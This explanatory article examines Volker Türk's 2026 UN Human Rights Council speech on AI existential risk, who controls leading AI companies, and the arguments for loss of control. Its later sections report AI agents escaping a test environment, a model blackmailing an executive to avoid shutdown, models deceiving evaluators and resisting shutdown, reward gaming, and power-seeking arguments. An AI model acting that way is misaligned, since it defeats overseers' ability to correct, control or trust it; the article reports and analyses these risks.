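# Volker Türk's September 2026 speech to the UN Human Rights Council on existential risk from AI

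## The speech and the council that heard it

Speaking to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that advanced forms of artificial intelligence (AI) might pose an existential risk to humanity. The term normally means a risk of human extinction, or of damage so drastic that humanity's prospects never recover. Türk also said that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. He asked the countries that host the technology or help to supply it to agree on red lines, which are limits on what AI may do, or on what people may use it for, that hold regardless of the benefit of crossing them.

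This passage took up about 350 words of a half-hour speech that was mainly about war, repression and inequality. Türk alluded to incidents, experiments, laws and proposals without explaining them, and the press did not always quote him accurately. Neither he nor the Council had the power to turn any of his requests into law.

### The office and the Council

The High Commissioner is the UN's chief human rights official and heads its human rights office (OHCHR). The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states have a vote, created the post in December 1993. The founding resolution, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), directs the High Commissioner to promote and protect all human rights, make recommendations to UN bodies, give governments advice and technical help when they request it, and maintain a dialogue with all governments. The Universal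 Rights Group, a think tank, divides the office's work into setting standards, monitoring, and supporting the application of standards on the ground. The resolution also requires the High Commissioner to respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states. It gives him no power to issue orders to governments, and it does not mention companies. His influence therefore rests mostly on access and publicity, and speeches are one of his main tools.

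The Council consists of 47 states, which the General Assembly elects by secret ballot for three-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. According to OHCHR's *Human Rights Council* (2017), an official booklet, it meets for at least ten weeks a year, usually in March, June and September. It reviews the record of every UN member once every four and a half years, appoints independent experts, and sets up commissions of inquiry, as it has for Syria and Burundi. It also has a forum where states, businesses and unions discuss the UN's principles on business and human rights. The Council's decisions are "not legally binding", according to the booklet. UN Indonesia's *United Nations Human Rights Council*, a summary of the Council's tasks, describes a resolution as "a strong political signal". If a majority of the Council voted for AI red lines, no government or AI company would be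 legally required to change anything.

The High Commissioner's global update surveys human rights around the world. Global Issues' *UN rights chief denounces ‘glorification of violence’* (2025), a copy of a UN News report on an earlier update, describes such a survey as usual at the start of Council sessions. The September 2026 update opened a session that ran until 7 October, and the United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) lists it as an oral update. Many countries get only a sentence or two in these updates, and Türk called his June one a "snapshot" in the video carried by *HRC 62* (2026), from the UN Office at Geneva (UNOG). Governments then respond in a general debate to the parts that concern them. Malta's delegate, for example, thanked Türk for the update in the United Nations recording and turned to his July visit to Lebanon. In September, Türk gave AI a lot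 of room for such an update, spending more words on it than on any single war.

### The fight over his second term

Türk is an Austrian lawyer who has spent nearly his whole career at the UN. He became High Commissioner in October 2022, for a term ending on 11 October 2026. On 17 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of the year, asked the General Assembly to give Türk four more years (Ultes, 2026, *Vote of the UN General Assembly to reappoint Volker Türk*). The Assembly decided on the request a week later.

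The General Assembly voted three times on Türk's reappointment, as the United Nations' *After Heated Debate, General Assembly Reappoints UN High Commission for Human Rights* recounts. The United States moved to postpone the matter and lost by 63 votes to 27, with 47 abstentions. Russia then proposed to keep Türk only until the end of 2026, another 81 days, and lost by 71 to 19, with 52 abstentions. The Assembly approved the full renewal on 24 July by 144 to 10, with 13 abstentions and 26 states not voting. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Nicaragua, Trinidad and Tobago, and the military-run Sahel states of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso voted against it.

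Russia, Israel and the US objected to the renewal of Türk's term for different reasons. Russia argued that the next Secretary-General should choose the High Commissioner. Israel's representative accused Türk's office of a politically motivated approach. The US representative called the renewal "classic UN cronyism" and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türk's term as UN human rights chief extended despite US warnings*, threatened that Washington would "immediately reassess our engagement, participation, and funding". CIVICUS Lens' *A divided vote for the UN’s human rights chief*, an analysis that welcomed the result, adds that the US particularly disliked Türk's criticism of its war on Iran and of deaths in migration detention. The US had already stopped funding UN agencies, which the CIVICUS Lens analysis blames for staff cuts at OHCHR.

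The US administration had also disengaged from the Council in 2025, accusing it of bias against Israel, according to Farge's Reuters report on the September speech, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

The host countries of the leading AI companies, chiefly the United States and China, would have to agree to what Türk asked for on AI. The United States had left the Council and voted against him. China was not among the ten countries that voted against him, but in the same speech he criticised Beijing over Tibet and Xinjiang, and Washington over 23 deaths in immigration custody since the start of the year. His appeal was never likely to have much influence in either capital. But 144 governments had just backed him, and he now has until October 2030 to keep returning to the subject. If he completes the term, he will be the first High Commissioner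 to serve two full ones.

### Where AI comes in the speech

The September speech was Türk's first to the Council since the vote, and parts of it read like a programme for his second term, with many plans for "the coming years". He began by describing what he called an age of extremes, and accused "tech moguls, populists and vested interests" of telling people that war, polarisation, climate chaos and technological upheaval are inevitable. He then spoke at length about war, citing more than 60 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since 1945. He discussed Iran, Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, the West Bank and Lebanon, condemned the reported use of fully autonomous drones, and listed seven ways his office would work for peace. He turned next to AI, and then to the climate, inequality, the repression of protest, discrimination and the death penalty.

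Some later parts of the speech relate to the AI passage. Türk complained of an "immense concentration of wealth and power in one small corner of humanity", and he described digital surveillance as a growing tool of repression in Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. His line about a handful of men belongs with these remarks. Almost everything else in the speech concerns what people with power do to people without it, but the existential warning concerns what the technology itself might do to everyone, including its owners.

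No single text of the speech is both complete and clean. UNOG's *HRC 63* (2026) has a video of the whole speech with a machine-made transcript. The transcript contains the full AI passage, but it also has serious errors. The two-state solution for Israel and Palestine appears as the "22 state solution", and the part on climate, which Türk apparently gave in French, is gibberish. UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, an edited text that OHCHR and UNOG put out together, has clean wording for much of the AI passage but leaves out the sentence on existential risk and the one on AI that is "too powerful". The text accompanies a video story of about seven minutes, so these sentences were most likely cut in ordinary editing. Türk certainly spoke both, since they appear in the transcript and in Raja (2026), *UN*, a report for the Third World Network that follows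 the passage almost line by line.

### The passage, claim by claim

After discussing war, Türk turned to threats to human rights that he called "unfamiliar, even unprecedented", and from there to AI. He said the relation between digital tools like AI and "our human nature, our human agency" would be a priority for the years ahead. Agency here means people's capacity to decide and act for themselves. The machine transcript has "for the US" after "priority", but those words aren't in the edited text, and Türk presumably said "for us".

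He then said that everyone admits the need for governance, "but where is the action?" Delay, he said, benefits only the big technology companies, "their owners and enablers". He did not explain who the enablers are. They could be investors, friendly governments, or both. A few sentences later, he praised several governments and UN bodies for acting, which is somewhat inconsistent with his complaint.

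Türk then said, "A handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI", which many reports used as their headline. He added that AI has, "we are repeatedly told", unimaginable computing capacity, a wording that distances him somewhat from the industry's boasts. He said these men talk about freedom, but it amounts to little more than "the freedom to exploit our data". This is a familiar human rights complaint about privacy and unaccountable power, and it would stand even if AI posed no danger to anyone's survival.

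Türk did not say who the men are. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three of the largest American AI developers, but the transcript contains no company's name. Farge writes that he spoke of the men "without naming any", and Gizmodo's *‘Handful of Men’ Have ‘Almost Unlimited Power’ Over AI* also found no companies or executives named in the speech. The mistake probably comes from a report by the news agency AFP, which The Next Web cites. In the AFP text, as printed in Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, the agency follows Türk's remark on escaping AI with its own background about an incident at OpenAI and similar ones reported by Anthropic, Meta and others. A hasty reader could take that background for part of the speech. The error matters because The Next Web closes by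 arguing that naming companies is one of the few things Türk's office can do, and that he did it.

Türk briefly acknowledged progress. He welcomed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN's expert body on the subject, and the creation of the Global Dialogue on AI, a UN forum for governments. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. He also singled out the European Commission for making online platforms accountable and South Korea for its governance of AI. South Korea had abstained in the vote on his renewal six weeks earlier.

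In the central sentence, which came next and begins with "However", Türk said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", a concern he shared with "industry insiders" whom he did not name. He cautiously presented the risk as a possibility and gave no probability, date or description of how it might come about.

Several reports made Türk's statement firmer or softer than it was. The AFP text in Prothom Alo opens with "existential threat to humanity" in quotation marks, then correctly quotes him further down as saying "risk". The words are close in meaning, but "threat" sounds more immediate. Global Issues' *AI* (2026), a copy of the UN News report, says the technology could become such a risk "if left unchecked", and Raja opens with the same condition. Türk's sentence included no condition, though it is fair to read one in because he soon called for action "before it is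 too late".

Farge reports that Türk did not elaborate on the existential risk he had in mind, but that a spokeswoman for his office said failures of powerful AI systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She also said that the capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, seem to be advancing faster than the safeguards. These are serious dangers, but most disruptions of a power grid or an election would fall far short of extinction or permanent ruin. It is unclear from her explanation whether the office uses "existential risk" more loosely than researchers do, or whether she was describing the more immediate and easily defended of Türk's concerns.

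Türk came closest to specifics when he said next that AI that escapes its developers' test environment, or blackmails them to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". Again, he attributed nothing to anyone. The first example almost certainly refers to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which some of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A test environment is a closed computer system meant to keep a model away from outside systems while its developer tries it out. Türk's spokeswoman brought up the same incident. For the second example, Gizmodo points to research that Anthropic published in 2025, in which a model tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut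 it down.

The sentence is a rather loose definition of "too powerful". Türk drew the line at conduct, when he could have chosen an amount of computing power or some dangerous skill, and conduct is an imperfect guide to power. A fairly weak system might get out of a carelessly built test environment. We can learn something about a model's tendencies from blackmail in an invented office, but less about how much it could do in a real one. But perhaps he was mainly naming two things that nobody should be content to see, and the sentence does that well enough.

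Türk then called for "an all-out effort" to put "cast iron guarantees" around the safety and security of AI. This is the strongest and least specific demand in the passage. He did not say who should give the guarantees, what they should cover, or what would count as one.

He promised to write to AI companies within days and urge them to take the steps within their control. The letter is dated 14 September. In the edited text of the speech, the companies are to reduce risks "now", and AFP understood him the same way. The machine transcript misplaces a full stop, ending the sentence at "reduce risks" and starting the next with "Now, at a minimum". The edited version makes more sense, and it means he wanted the companies to act immediately, without waiting for governments.

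Türk wanted governments to set "agreed" red lines. At a minimum, he said, countries hosting AI and "those involved in its supply chains" should come together around them. Those supply chains extend beyond the United States and China, since the chips and the machines that make them come from several other countries, though Türk did not list any. He also did not propose a specific red line, unless his remark about escape and blackmail counts as one. According to the UN News report in Global Issues, he warned that without "binding rules" AI could become impossible to control, but neither the word "binding" nor that warning is in the transcript. He left open whether states should agree on limits in a treaty, which would bind those that join it, or in a non-binding declaration.

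Türk also asked for "independent verification", which in AI policy means that people outside the developer's control check its safety claims. He asked too for "much stronger collaboration on security within the industry". The same wording appears in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026), a Euronews report written with AFP, but UN News has "closer cooperation on safety within the sector", a slightly different request. Security usually means protecting systems and their contents from intruders, or keeping an AI model within its limits, while safety is the broader question of whether a system does harm. Türk may have intended no distinction, since he had just spoken of "safety and security" together. He did not say what the verifiers should inspect or whom they should answer to.

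Near the end, Türk spent one sentence on topics more usual for a human rights office. He said "we also need to consider" the effects of AI on human rights in employment practices, the fundamental principles of democracy and the environment. The Next Web describes this as a call for assessments, which suggests a formal procedure, but Türk only asked that people consider the effects. He gave no examples of harm in any of these areas.

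Türk went on to say it was "little wonder people are rejecting AI", some to the point of not using it at all, though he gave no figures. He told governments and companies to pay attention. He said human rights offer a way through these difficult issues, and that he would look for solutions with everyone calling for "technology that serves humanity, rather than the other way round".

He ended this part of the speech by saying that technology is no "magic wand" and that progress in it has to go with action on humanity's other problems. The transcription software lost the "magic wand" wording, which comes from Raja. Türk then turned to the cost of fossil fuels and a summer of heatwaves that had killed an estimated 35,000 people in Europe.

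## Who holds power over AI

In his sentence about a handful of men, Türk claims that very few people control AI and that almost nothing limits their power. The first claim is fairly easy to check against company filings from 2026. The second is harder to judge because it depends on what governments, suppliers, staff and customers could do to stop these people, and whether they would do it.

### Who controls the five companies

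As of late 2026, control of the best-known American developers looks like this:

| Company | Who runs it | Formal basis of control | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | A nonprofit foundation appoints every director | The foundation's board, on which Altman sits; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president and chair | A trust elects four of seven directors; seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters | The board, and the trust through the directors it elects |
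| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of the parent company, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes | No shareholder or group of shareholders |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, chief executive and chairman | Musk holds about 82% of the votes | No shareholder or group of shareholders |

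Like many founders in the technology industry, those of Google and Meta hold shares with extra votes, which keep them in charge while they own a small part of their companies. Zuckerberg, for instance, owns less than 15% of Meta. Musk's position is even stronger, and SpaceX publishes the figures needed to calculate it.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, on 2 February 2026, according to the prospectus for SpaceX's first sale of shares to the public (*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1*, 2026). SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and its Class B shares have ten.

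SpaceX had 8,246,541,218 Class A shares and 5,334,522,491 Class B shares on 15 October, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, so Class B has 87% of the votes with 39% of the shares.

When SpaceX filed for its IPO in May, Musk owned 93.6% of its Class B shares and 12.3% of its Class A shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes (investingLive, 2026). If he still owns the same proportion of Class B, those shares alone now give him 81% of the votes (0.936 × 53.3 ÷ 61.6). His Class A shares add a little more, which fits the 82.4% that Fortune (2026) gave in early June as his share after the offering. Selling roughly $80 billion of stock to the public reduced his share of the votes by less than three percentage points.

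If every other shareholder voted against Musk, he would still win by more than four to one. He could also give up a lot of stock and keep a majority of the votes. A majority takes about 30.8 billion votes, or 3.1 billion Class B shares, and on the same assumption he has about 5 billion of those shares.

The rules for Class B shares also protect Musk. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B shares exist. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to this rule in a June letter. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, Fortune (2026) reported in May, so he could not be removed without his own vote.

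Investors have some reason to accept this, although most of the people Türk is worried about don't own the shares. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The finance professor Jay Ritter compiled these figures, which appear in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

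### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to give someone authority over the people who run the company. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors are legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

The main check on Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under the terms in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder decisions. Any four of them can direct that share, according to Wise in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to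 give away 80% of that. They would still keep the special share, which lapses only after the group holding it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

On paper the trustees outrank the founders, since a board can dismiss a chief executive, but it is less clear that the trustees would prevail in a real conflict. In early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Its choices therefore made up half of the six directors, and the chief executive could break ties. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

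The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by KSL, the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's usual requirement of an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

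The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI's commercial company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This control comes from special rights, since the Foundation held only 26% of the shares when the company restructured in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain say the Foundation's right to dismiss directors is not exclusive, so somebody else may be able to dismiss them too.

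The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also announced a condition that, on safety and security, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", as quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. These powers over releases are more specific than any that Anthropic's trust seems to have.

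But nearly the same people sit on both OpenAI boards, including Altman. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so it has a lot to gain from the company's growth. It helps somewhat that two Foundation directors, the committee's chair Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, have no vote on the commercial board. Altman, or someone designated in his place, makes the first decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains, and the committee would have to step in against him.

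OpenAI's directors have tried to overrule Altman once, when they fired him in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the firing. Altman now looks very hard to remove, but he owed his return to employees and investors, who could presumably turn against him too.

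Altman, Anthropic's seven founders, Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk are twelve people, eleven of them men. Türk's phrase "a handful of men" is therefore about right for the American industry, though it leaves out Daniela Amodei, and this count excludes the Chinese developers. Türk had made the point about men before, saying in a February interview with UN News (2026) that AI will have unconscious bias built into it "if only men are developing AI".

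### Models and computing power

The companies these twelve people control also make most of the best models. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Newcomers would struggle to pay for the computing power to compete with companies such as Anthropic, which has $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, probably because he also counts contracts other than leases.

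Much of this money circulates among a few companies. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers it loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google invested about $10 billion at the same time and may invest another $10 billion later. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Musk's company would therefore lose a large source of income if Anthropic, one of his main rivals, stopped renting from it.

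These suppliers have little formal say. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI came without the right to appoint a director. They have leverage mainly because nobody can train a frontier model without chips and data centres. This dependence limits each of the twelve, including Anthropic's founders, who can outvote all their other shareholders but still need the suppliers' hardware. It does little to protect the public, though, because the suppliers profit when AI companies grow, and some of them belong to the same small group.

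### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones.

Western companies have released open-weight models too. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on two coding tests.

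Because the gap is only a few months, many customers could switch to something nearly as good if OpenAI raised its prices steeply or cut off a country, so no single company decides who can use capable AI. Downloadable models do less to spread the power to build it, because the largest ones need expensive hardware even to run and their makers still choose what to release. Amazon is also not an outsider, since it holds shares in Anthropic.

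Open models also bring Türk's worries about concentrated power and existential risk into conflict. Publishing a model's weights takes power away from a handful of men, but nobody can switch off all the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Someone who cares mostly about existential risk may therefore want fewer open models than someone who cares mostly about concentrated power.

### Governments and courts

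The US government has shown that it can act forcefully against a leading AI company. Early in 2026, Anthropic was the only major AI company working with the Pentagon on classified systems. Officials wanted terms allowing "any lawful purpose", and the talks broke down, mainly over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used for foreign companies thought to endanger national security, according to Gizmodo.

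Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In one, a federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against the company in violation of its First Amendment right to free speech, and had denied it due process under the Fifth Amendment. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the ruling to 27 August 2026. The other case was still before an appeals court in Washington in September.

After the August ruling, Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, wrote that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had acted under two supply-chain laws. The ruling may have dealt with only one of them, which might explain Michael's statement.

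The dispute shows that AI companies' power has limits, since the US government could label one of them a security threat over a contract. But the August ruling restrained the government and protected the company's freedom to refuse. What Anthropic resisted was also close to what Türk opposes. In the same speech, he called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. Anthropic deserves credit for holding out for a limit the government did not want, but different founders might have signed the contract.

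Other public bodies have forced companies to pay or to change their practices. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after fighting off shareholder activists on the subject for years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to accept that its safety committee can halt releases. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU.

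But these bodies mostly punish harm after it happens or set limited conditions. The companies still decide what to train, how quickly, and usually when to release it. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and chose not to develop image and video generators. These may have been good decisions, but Anthropic made them itself and could reverse them.

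Competition also constrains the companies, but it hardly pushes them towards caution. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. So "almost unlimited" is wrong as a description of the companies' legal and market position, but much closer to the truth about the decisions that matter most for safety.

### Freedom and data

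Türk also said that the men's talk of freedom amounts to "little more than the freedom to exploit our data". He quoted nobody, but Altman offers an example. When OpenAI announced its IPO filing in June, Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed and that a handful of companies or governments should not control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Türk seems to agree with him that control should not rest with a handful.

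The part about data is well founded. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text and images from the public web, on books, and in many cases on people's conversations with chatbots. Most of the people who created this material never meaningfully agreed to its use.

The rules depend on the place and the kind of data. American copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. It paid $450 million on 19 August 2026, and according to AllMind the next payment is due by September 2027. In the EU, companies also need a legal ground to process personal data. Meta has relied on its "legitimate interests" to train on adults' public posts, and lets users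 object.

The companies argue that a model learns general patterns from its training data, as a person does from reading, and does not replace the originals. They also say that users can opt out. The first argument has had some success in American courts. The second is weaker because an opt-out protects only people who know about it, and someone whose old blog post was included in a training set has no account where they can change the setting.

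Customers with money have more leverage over AI companies than ordinary users, who rarely affect how a company performs. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the company's troubles in a quarter when it struggled against competitors.

Even so, Türk's "little more than" goes too far. The freedom that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon had a lot to do with keeping AI out of domestic surveillance, which is nearly the opposite of exploiting people's data. Many people who argue for fewer rules on AI sincerely care about open research or cheap access. Türk's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that companies have a large and profitable freedom to use data, and that the public mostly didn't choose to give it to them.

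### Are people rejecting AI?

Surveys support Türk more on how people feel about AI than on how they behave. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. A survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG (2025) found that 46% were willing to trust AI, while 66% used it regularly. SpaceX's prospectus cites a December 2025 YouGov survey titled *Most Americans Use AI but Still Don’t Trust It*.

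More than a billion people now use AI, so most people are not refusing it outright, but use doesn't prove approval. Employers require some people to use AI, and others get it in a phone or a search engine without asking for it. A person can also rely on AI for some purposes and avoid it for others, such as medical advice or writing to friends, which a count of users would not show.

If large numbers of people stopped using AI, that would limit AI companies' power more directly than most laws have so far, because the companies need the revenue to pay for computing. There is little sign of this in Anthropic's revenue, which reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz called that result disappointing.

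## The claim that AI could threaten humanity's existence

Türk told the Council that he shared the concerns of "industry insiders" about an existential risk from AI, but he gave no argument for it. The insiders argue that companies could build AI that outperforms people and has aims its makers did not want, and that this AI could resist correction and cause permanent harm. A separate argument requires only that people use powerful AI for terrible ends.

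### How people could lose control

The leading AI companies say openly that they want to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and they have made a lot of progress. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper by an academic AI researcher, observes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers would confidently say AI will remain unable to do for long.

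Insiders worry most about AI taking over AI research itself. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that, on current trends and with enough computing power, an AI system could design and develop its own successor, according to Daily Sabah. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Whether it would keep accelerating depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, and doubling the total research effort more than doubles what the software can do with a given amount of computing power, each round of improvement arrives sooner than the last; if the gain is less than double, progress slows down again. Estimates of this gain vary widely, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress in either case.

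*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. The argument for existential risk doesn't strictly depend on explosive growth, because it would also apply if AI took thirty years to overtake people. Speed matters mainly because it leaves less time to notice and fix problems.

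An AI system has an "aim", in the sense used here, if it reliably acts to bring about some result, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well on some measure. Training preserves whatever tendencies produce good scores, and developers do not write the model's aims into it themselves. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit targets that kept reappearing. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

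In that case, OpenAI's researchers had rewarded the wrong thing and could see the failure. A model can also go wrong when the reward is right, if it learns an aim that produces the intended behaviour throughout training but not elsewhere. Similarly, an employee who cares about customers and one who cares about promotion may behave identically until the boss stops checking. A developer cannot tell from good training scores which aim a model has learned.

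An AI system with almost any aim is supposed to have a reason to resist correction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. A capable system therefore has a reason to stay on, to keep its aim unaltered, and to gather money, computing power and influence. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this. In a broad class of idealised decision problems, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open, and being shut down closes them. But the theorem applies to perfect decision-makers, which trained models are not, so it doesn't show how strong this incentive would be in a real system.

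A system that understands its situation well enough might also behave well during tests, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to retrain it. This makes it hard to settle the matter by testing and, as critics reasonably complain, hard to refute the argument. There is now some evidence for the argument's earlier steps. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, a think tank that polls American voters, summarises the case for safeguards: frontier models have pursued goals that their operators did not set, deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. The blackmail experiments that Türk alluded to are also part of this evidence, though their scenarios were invented.

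The last step in the argument is that losing control of AI could be irreversible. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and airlines fix the other planes. Nobody could correct an AI system this way if it had copied itself to servers around the world, or if governments and companies depended on it too heavily to turn it off. Losing control would not by itself kill anyone. Insiders who expect deaths usually reason that a very powerful system would use up what people need to live, or kill people who might interfere, much as people have wiped out other species without hating them. A permanent loss of control would count as existential even if everyone survived, because humanity could no longer decide its own future. Humanity could also lose control gradually, if competition pushed firms and governments to hand over one decision after another until they could not take them back.

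In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, gave each claim in an argument of this kind a probability on the assumption that the earlier claims were true.

| Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that makes and carries out strategic plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
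| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that is unsafe but still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This continues until people have permanently lost nearly all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are guesses, and changing the third from 40% to 80% doubles the result. But the table helps show where two people disagree. Someone who thinks the whole idea is absurd should be able to say which number is wrong and what it should be.

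### What people could do with it

The argument about divergent aims doesn't apply to misuse, because people could do harm with a perfectly obedient system. The most discussed danger is a biological weapon. AIPI notes in its account of the case for safeguards that the same abilities that speed up drug discovery also make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier. An engineered pandemic could kill an enormous number of people, but killing everyone is much harder because some populations are isolated and survivors would take precautions.

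A small group could also misuse AI to seize power, which is closer to what Türk usually worries about. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with an army and administration of obedient AI would not have that problem, and the regime might last indefinitely.

As with open-weight models, spreading the technology makes it harder for a few people to take over, but easier for a small group to carry out an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts about AI's future, and 54% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other groups by 2035, while 46% expected it to stay with a few actors.

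### Insiders who had said so

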